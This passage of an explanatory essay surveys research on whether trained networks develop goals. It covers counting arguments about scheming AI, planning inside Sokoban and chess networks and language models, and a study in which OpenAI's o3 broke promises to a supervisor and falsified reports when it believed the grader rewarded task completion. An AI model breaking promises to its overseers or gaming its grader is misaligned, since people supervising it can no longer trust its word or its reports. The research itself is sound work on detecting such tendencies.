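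Mini and colleagues then examined the inside of the network. About halfway through, 128 channels each hold a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, and 11 of them track where the cheese is. The researchers replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze to test whether they affect behavior. The network's preferred action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

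Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. But places far from the usual route to the top right were harder to target, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other mechanisms for tracking the cheese. The researchers could also weaken the pull of the cheese or strengthen the pull of the corner by adding or subtracting patterns of activity, and the two changes also worked when combined. However, adding the cheese pattern didn't make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner pattern didn't make it avoid the corner.

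The results fit shard theory well, since two attractions compete and the situation affects which one wins. They also fit a single objective that gives some weight to cheese and some to the corner, with less weight for things that look far away. A person's choice between a nearby café and a better one across town also depends on context, yet they may be weighing everything on one scale. The study didn't test whether the network compares routes before it moves, so it doesn't show whether these attractions are mesa-objectives. It is some evidence against the idea that training never produces anything like a goal slot, because a small part of this network holds a target that researchers can change without removing its ability to navigate mazes.

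### The counting argument and its parody

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses an argument that doesn't require looking inside a network. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still get a high reward, because behaving well in training helps it pursue that goal later, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals. So "more" of the models that get a high reward are schemers, and training will probably produce one unless something favors non-schemers.

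Belrose and Pope answer with a parody of the counting argument. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using only 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that get those 992 right, whatever they output for the rest, is 19,999 raised to the power 99,999,008. Almost all of them are useless on new problems. By the argument's logic, the network should have memorized its examples without learning addition, but such networks do generalize to new problems.

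Training avoids the bad functions even though networks can represent them. Another team deliberately trained classifiers that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoided these networks, although their parameters were usually close to those of networks that generalize well. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible schemers doesn't indicate how likely training is to produce one, and they put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

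Evan Hubinger replied in the comments that the parody is wrong to count functions rather than parameter settings. Training selects parameter settings, and simple functions have more of them, as Wentworth argued about compact solutions. As an invented example, suppose a program has 20 bits. A program that memorizes its training examples needs 18 bits to store them, leaving 2 for its answers to new problems. A program that uses a simple rule needs 5 bits for the rule, and the other 15 can be anything, so many different programs implement the same rule.

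| | Memorizing | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Different functions | 4 | 1 |
| Different programs | 4 | 32,768 |

Counting functions favors memorizing, but the proper method is to count programs, which overwhelmingly favors learning the rule and so predicts that networks generalize. Hubinger holds that we can learn nothing from the parody's failure about arguments that count programs.

This defends counting as a method but doesn't supply a count of schemers. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (March 2024), Turner says a repaired counting argument would need to estimate how much of the parameter space leads to scheming, and reports that Hubinger agrees nobody understands that space well enough. Turner's own claim covers only models that developers train to predict text and then adjust lightly with human feedback. It excludes systems deliberately trained to be autonomous agents, which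 Hubinger identified in 2025 as the main danger.

In a comment on a later review of Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. The list of possible goals that starts "aardvark, abacus" is much longer than the list containing only "helpfulness". Equivalently, a program that leaves its goal unspecified and reads whatever random bits are in memory is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. If the system can scheme, any goal is compatible with good behavior in training. Byrnes accepted that counting provides negligible evidence if it cannot, and that the extra computation deception takes counts against it to some degree.

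Byrnes's program has a goal slot with random contents, so the reply works only if networks have something similar, which is why the dispute about goal realism matters here. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes treating possibilities as equally likely only when they concern something fundamental that explains the rest. If goals explain behavior, Huemer's rule could permit counting goals while forbidding the parody's count of behaviors. Belrose has said that the attack on goal realism was meant to block this use of the rule, and that readers who already reject such reasoning don't need the attack.

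Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, in which the many ways to become a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously until there is better evidence. Suppose a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and Bob ate out on Saturday. If we don't know Bob's tastes, we can reasonably guess that he probably had Chinese food. Learning that he recently played golf, in a city with ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, shouldn't change that guess much. Similarly, training's tendency to produce networks that generalize is evidence against scheming only if schemers resemble networks that memorize. Carlsmith doubts that they do, because a schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterward.

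Carlsmith also thought that anyone with direct evidence that training disfavors schemers should argue from that evidence. Belrose and Pope briefly offer some. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. They also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires. The second argument is weaker now that models can write out their reasoning over thousands of steps.

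In May 2026, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* compared the problem to a paradox in geometry. Draw a triangle with three equal sides inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, then draw a random line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means:

- It is 1/3 if two random points on the circle fix the ends of the line.
- It is 1/2 if a random point along a random radius fixes where the line crosses that radius at a right angle.
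- It is 1/4 if a random point inside the circle fixes the middle of the line.

According to the post, counting an AI's possible goals has the same defect, because the result depends on how one describes the space of possible minds. Its author still believes such arguments provide some evidence, and sees this as a possible disagreement with Belrose and Pope. The disagreement may be small, since Belrose has defended "no evidence" as a fair description of negligible evidence.

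A commenter objected that human-friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any such space, unless someone built a preference for them into the description. The author replied with an example from biology. Of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small share would produce one with legs, yet legs are common among intelligent animals because natural selection favored them. The example shows that the right selection process can make a tiny share of the possibilities the usual outcome, but it doesn't show whether AI training favors goals that are safe for people.

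## What researchers found inside a Sokoban network, a chess network and language models

Arguments about parameter space are attempts to predict what training will produce. Researchers can also examine a trained network directly. The maze study found competing attractions but didn't test whether the network compares routes. Studies of two harder games, Sokoban and chess, have since come closer to answering that question.

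### A network that learned to plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network with 1.29 million parameters on 900,000 levels of four boxes each. The network received a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

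Nobody gave the network a planner or a model of the game's rules. But it is recurrent. It runs the same three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state forward to the next move. Vendrov accepted that search is easier to learn when a network can reuse the same parameters, as this one can. The levels also vary a great deal, like the randomized mazes that Vendrov treats as an exception.

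A simple statistical model could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead from the Sokoban network's internal state, with over 90% accuracy. Giving the network six extra steps of computation at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%. The network sometimes walked in circles, and its plan changed 60% faster while it did so, which suggests that it used the time to plan. Even so, the researchers concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network did not search, because they found no sign that it scored each plan and compared the scores.

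A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. The researchers call 59 of them path channels because they store future moves. A high number on some square of a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds its plan as follows:

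1. It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Its learned weights lengthen each piece square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favor straight lines over turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along any path that runs into them. This erases the dead end and lets another path grow.
4. Where two paths leave a square in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains.

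On one test level, a path growing back from the target went up a corridor, turned and hit a wall. Negative numbers then spread back to the last junction, where the path turned a different way and reached the box. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the path went straight through it. Four other networks, trained from different random starting parameters, developed similar channels and weights.

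The researchers also erased what some channels had stored from the previous step, so the network had to recompute those channels from the current picture of the board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the gap is not only due to there being more path channels. When the researchers edited the channels for box and agent movement to indicate a different move, the network's action changed to match in 88.1% of cases.

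### Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. In their view, the numbers in the path channels also act as values, because paths with higher numbers beat paths with lower ones. These values differ from the training reward in that they don't account for path length. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so an accurate estimate of reward would be lower for a longer path. The network usually picks the shorter path anyway, because it grows all paths at the same speed and the shorter one connects first.

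To test this, the researchers gave the network two partly built paths to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each path was missing two squares, the network chose the longer one and earned about 0.6 less reward than it would have on the shorter one. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter path was missing two, it chose the shorter one.

The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires a search and an explicitly represented objective. The Sokoban network fits the search requirement well, since it grows several partial plans, drops those that fail and selects among the rest. The objective is harder to find. Some channels mark where the targets are, but the preference for putting boxes on them lies in the weights that start paths at the targets. The number that records a path also determines whether the path survives, so it serves as both the plan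 and its score. A skeptic could reasonably describe the network as a set of excellent rules for drawing paths.

If the objective is explicit, researchers should be able to change it without disrupting the planning. The edits described above changed the plan, either by turning a box in another direction or by making the network choose another route. A more informative experiment would be to edit the channels that mark the targets so that they indicate an empty square, then check whether the network plans a route for a box to that square. In the maze network, changing a single number often had a similar effect.

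The Sokoban network is therefore strong evidence that gradient descent can produce inner search without a built-in planner, and weaker evidence that it produces a mesa-objective. Some of the network's behavior is also hard to explain as the pursuit of one objective. For example, moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the network's choice of plan for no apparent reason.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

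Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine. In normal play, its neural network suggests moves and rates positions while a hand-coded tree search explores possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network has 109 million parameters and plays very strongly even with only one pass through its 15 layers for each position.

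They collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn captures it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move before it plays the knight's. Three experiments suggest that it does:

- The researchers replaced the network's activity on one square with activity from a slightly different position. Doing this on the square where the player's second move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the unrelated squares, the equivalent cut was to about 37%.
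- One number in the network often controls how much information flows from the square of the player's second move to the square of the first. Setting it to zero had an effect at least as large as a cut from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- A simple program that read the network's activity could name the player's second move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of program managed 15% on a network with random parameters.

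Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play, so they didn't test whether the network compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of moves as far ahead as the player's fourth, though the signal was weak at that distance. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it compares the two lines.

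Cruz could not determine whether the network was truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. A network trained on millions of knight sacrifices could learn one large pattern that includes the square where the rook will land. It would then represent the future move without working out its consequences. The experiments make it unlikely that the network is purely reactive, but they leave open a wide range of possibilities between a learned pattern and a general search procedure.

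Leela's training also limits what the result shows about ordinary networks, because the network learned to imitate how often an explicit tree search had visited each move. The training data therefore contained the search's answers, though not the steps that led to them. Gradient descent still had to find a way to produce those answers in one pass, and it apparently found some look-ahead. The Sokoban network is better evidence about what training produces without targets from a search.

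### Solutions that the chess network finds and doesn't play

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked at what the same chess network would play if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice partway through but not at the end. They collected 8,648 such puzzles and used similar filters to collect 23,601 that the network solves. Because they selected puzzles for this failure, the figures don't indicate how often it happens in ordinary games.

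The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. Disrupting the square of the player's second move had about the same effect as before, and a simple program could read that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The network also estimates the player's chances of winning, and in 97% of cases this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the network usually preferred a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favor safe play too strongly. They tested this by adding a pattern to a late layer's activity, which made the network give less weight to its opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change fixed 519 failures and caused 129 new ones, so the network's caution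 sometimes helps it find the correct move.

The training objective doesn't favor the mistakes. When the researchers ran the tree search from training on the 8,648 puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. The mistakes most likely happen because caution works in typical positions and the network also applies it in rare ones where it fails.

This result is good evidence for Belrose and Pope's view that finding a search inside a system isn't enough to predict what the system will do. The chess network's look-ahead is one influence on its move, and a learned heuristic can outweigh it. But the example is only slightly reassuring about safety. Look-ahead still prevails in most of the puzzles, and a small change to one layer restored its influence in most of the others. A dangerous plan that heuristics normally suppress could regain influence in the same way.

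### Planning and heuristics in language models

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but they sometimes prepare for a later one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different second line, with its earlier words fitted to "habit".

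*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) proposes a test for planning with two conditions. A model's internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, and it must also cause the model to write the words that lead up to it. For instance, if a model is going to answer "elephant", its representation of that word should cause it to write "an" rather than "a". This test is stricter than predicting a model's later words from its internal activity, which is not enough to show planning. The paper gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, whose future output is easy to predict even though it doesn't need a plan.

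*What's the plan?* (2026) uses a similar two-part test and reports evidence that 23 open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, plan ahead when writing rhymes and answering questions. Adding patterns to the models' activity changed both the planned word and the words before it. This kind of planning is therefore not limited to the largest models.

Language models may not plan very far ahead, however. In a task where two models generated random samples, *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found that the models' activity carried much less information about later samples than about the next few. The signal grew stronger as the models' own output accumulated, which could mean either that they were settling on a plan or that the output was becoming more regular. Predicting samples from the models' activity isn't enough to distinguish these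 explanations. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes the information a model contains from the information it uses.

According to Sandmann and colleagues, Nikankin and co-authors found in 2025 that networks can also do arithmetic with many heuristics instead of a general algorithm. To add 47 and 38, for example, one heuristic might favor answers between 80 and 89 and another might favor answers ending in 5. Together they pick out 85, although neither computes the sum. Skeptics would predict this result, and it is a reason to be wary of inferring an algorithm from correct answers.

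So language models contain both planning and collections of heuristics, sometimes for tasks of similar difficulty. The planning researchers have found in them mostly concerns a word or phrase a short distance ahead. A planned rhyme is a goal in a weak sense, because it guides the words before it, but the model no longer uses it once the line is finished.

### In-context learning as "mesa-optimization"

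Some researchers use "mesa-optimization" in a quite different sense, to explain in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers do this by solving a small optimization problem as they run.

Suppose a prompt contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the model has to predict y for a new number x. It could look for a multiplier w that makes the squared error small:

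L(w) = ½ Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent from w = 0, with step size η, gives

w = η Σ xᵢ yᵢ, so the prediction is w x = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ x)

The last sum multiplies each earlier answer yᵢ by a measure of how well its xᵢ matches the new x. Attention layers are the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the text, and a simplified attention layer can compute exactly this kind of sum. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, w is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6, which is correct.

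This calculation is optimization, because it reduces an error, but Taufeeque and colleagues point out that it isn't agentic behavior. The objective ranks values of w by how well they fit the numbers in the prompt. It doesn't rank actions by their effects on the world, and nothing in the calculation would lead a model to seek out easier examples or to stop someone from changing the prompt. The calculation is closer to the fixed recipe for solving linear equations, which isn't search as either Vendrov or Wentworth uses the word. Finding it in a language model therefore isn't evidence that the model has goals.

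### Whether a model follows its grader

Researchers can also test for goals without looking inside a network, by changing what it believes and watching what it does. Someone flying to New York to see a friend should change their ticket if they learn that the friend has moved to Boston. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues used this idea to study OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

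The researchers trained two copies of each version of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what leadership demands, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Each copy was then given a coding task that required a certain tool and had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

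| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The researchers also taught the models conflicting preferences about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

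Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training other models to please a known party and testing whether the method could identify that party. It usually could, but a model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

These results are relevant to goals because the late version did more than follow a fixed habit. It kept or broke the same promise depending on what it believed the grader wanted. But Højmark and colleagues measured this only on particular kinds of task, and they expect the tendency to depend on context. Such dependence is compatible with a shard that is active when a task resembles the model's training. Their method also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another aim.

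The experiment also doesn't reveal inner search, since a learned heuristic for pleasing the grader could produce the same results. The model's written reasoning sometimes compares options. In one run that the researchers chose as an illustration, a late version considered in its reasoning whether to admit that it couldn't finish the task, predicted that the grader would fail it, and decided to break its promise. This resembles the 2019 picture of a system that compares options by an objective, but the comparison is in the text and doesn't show that the network performs a similar search internally. Højmark and colleagues also warn that written reasoning often doesn't match what a model goes on to do.
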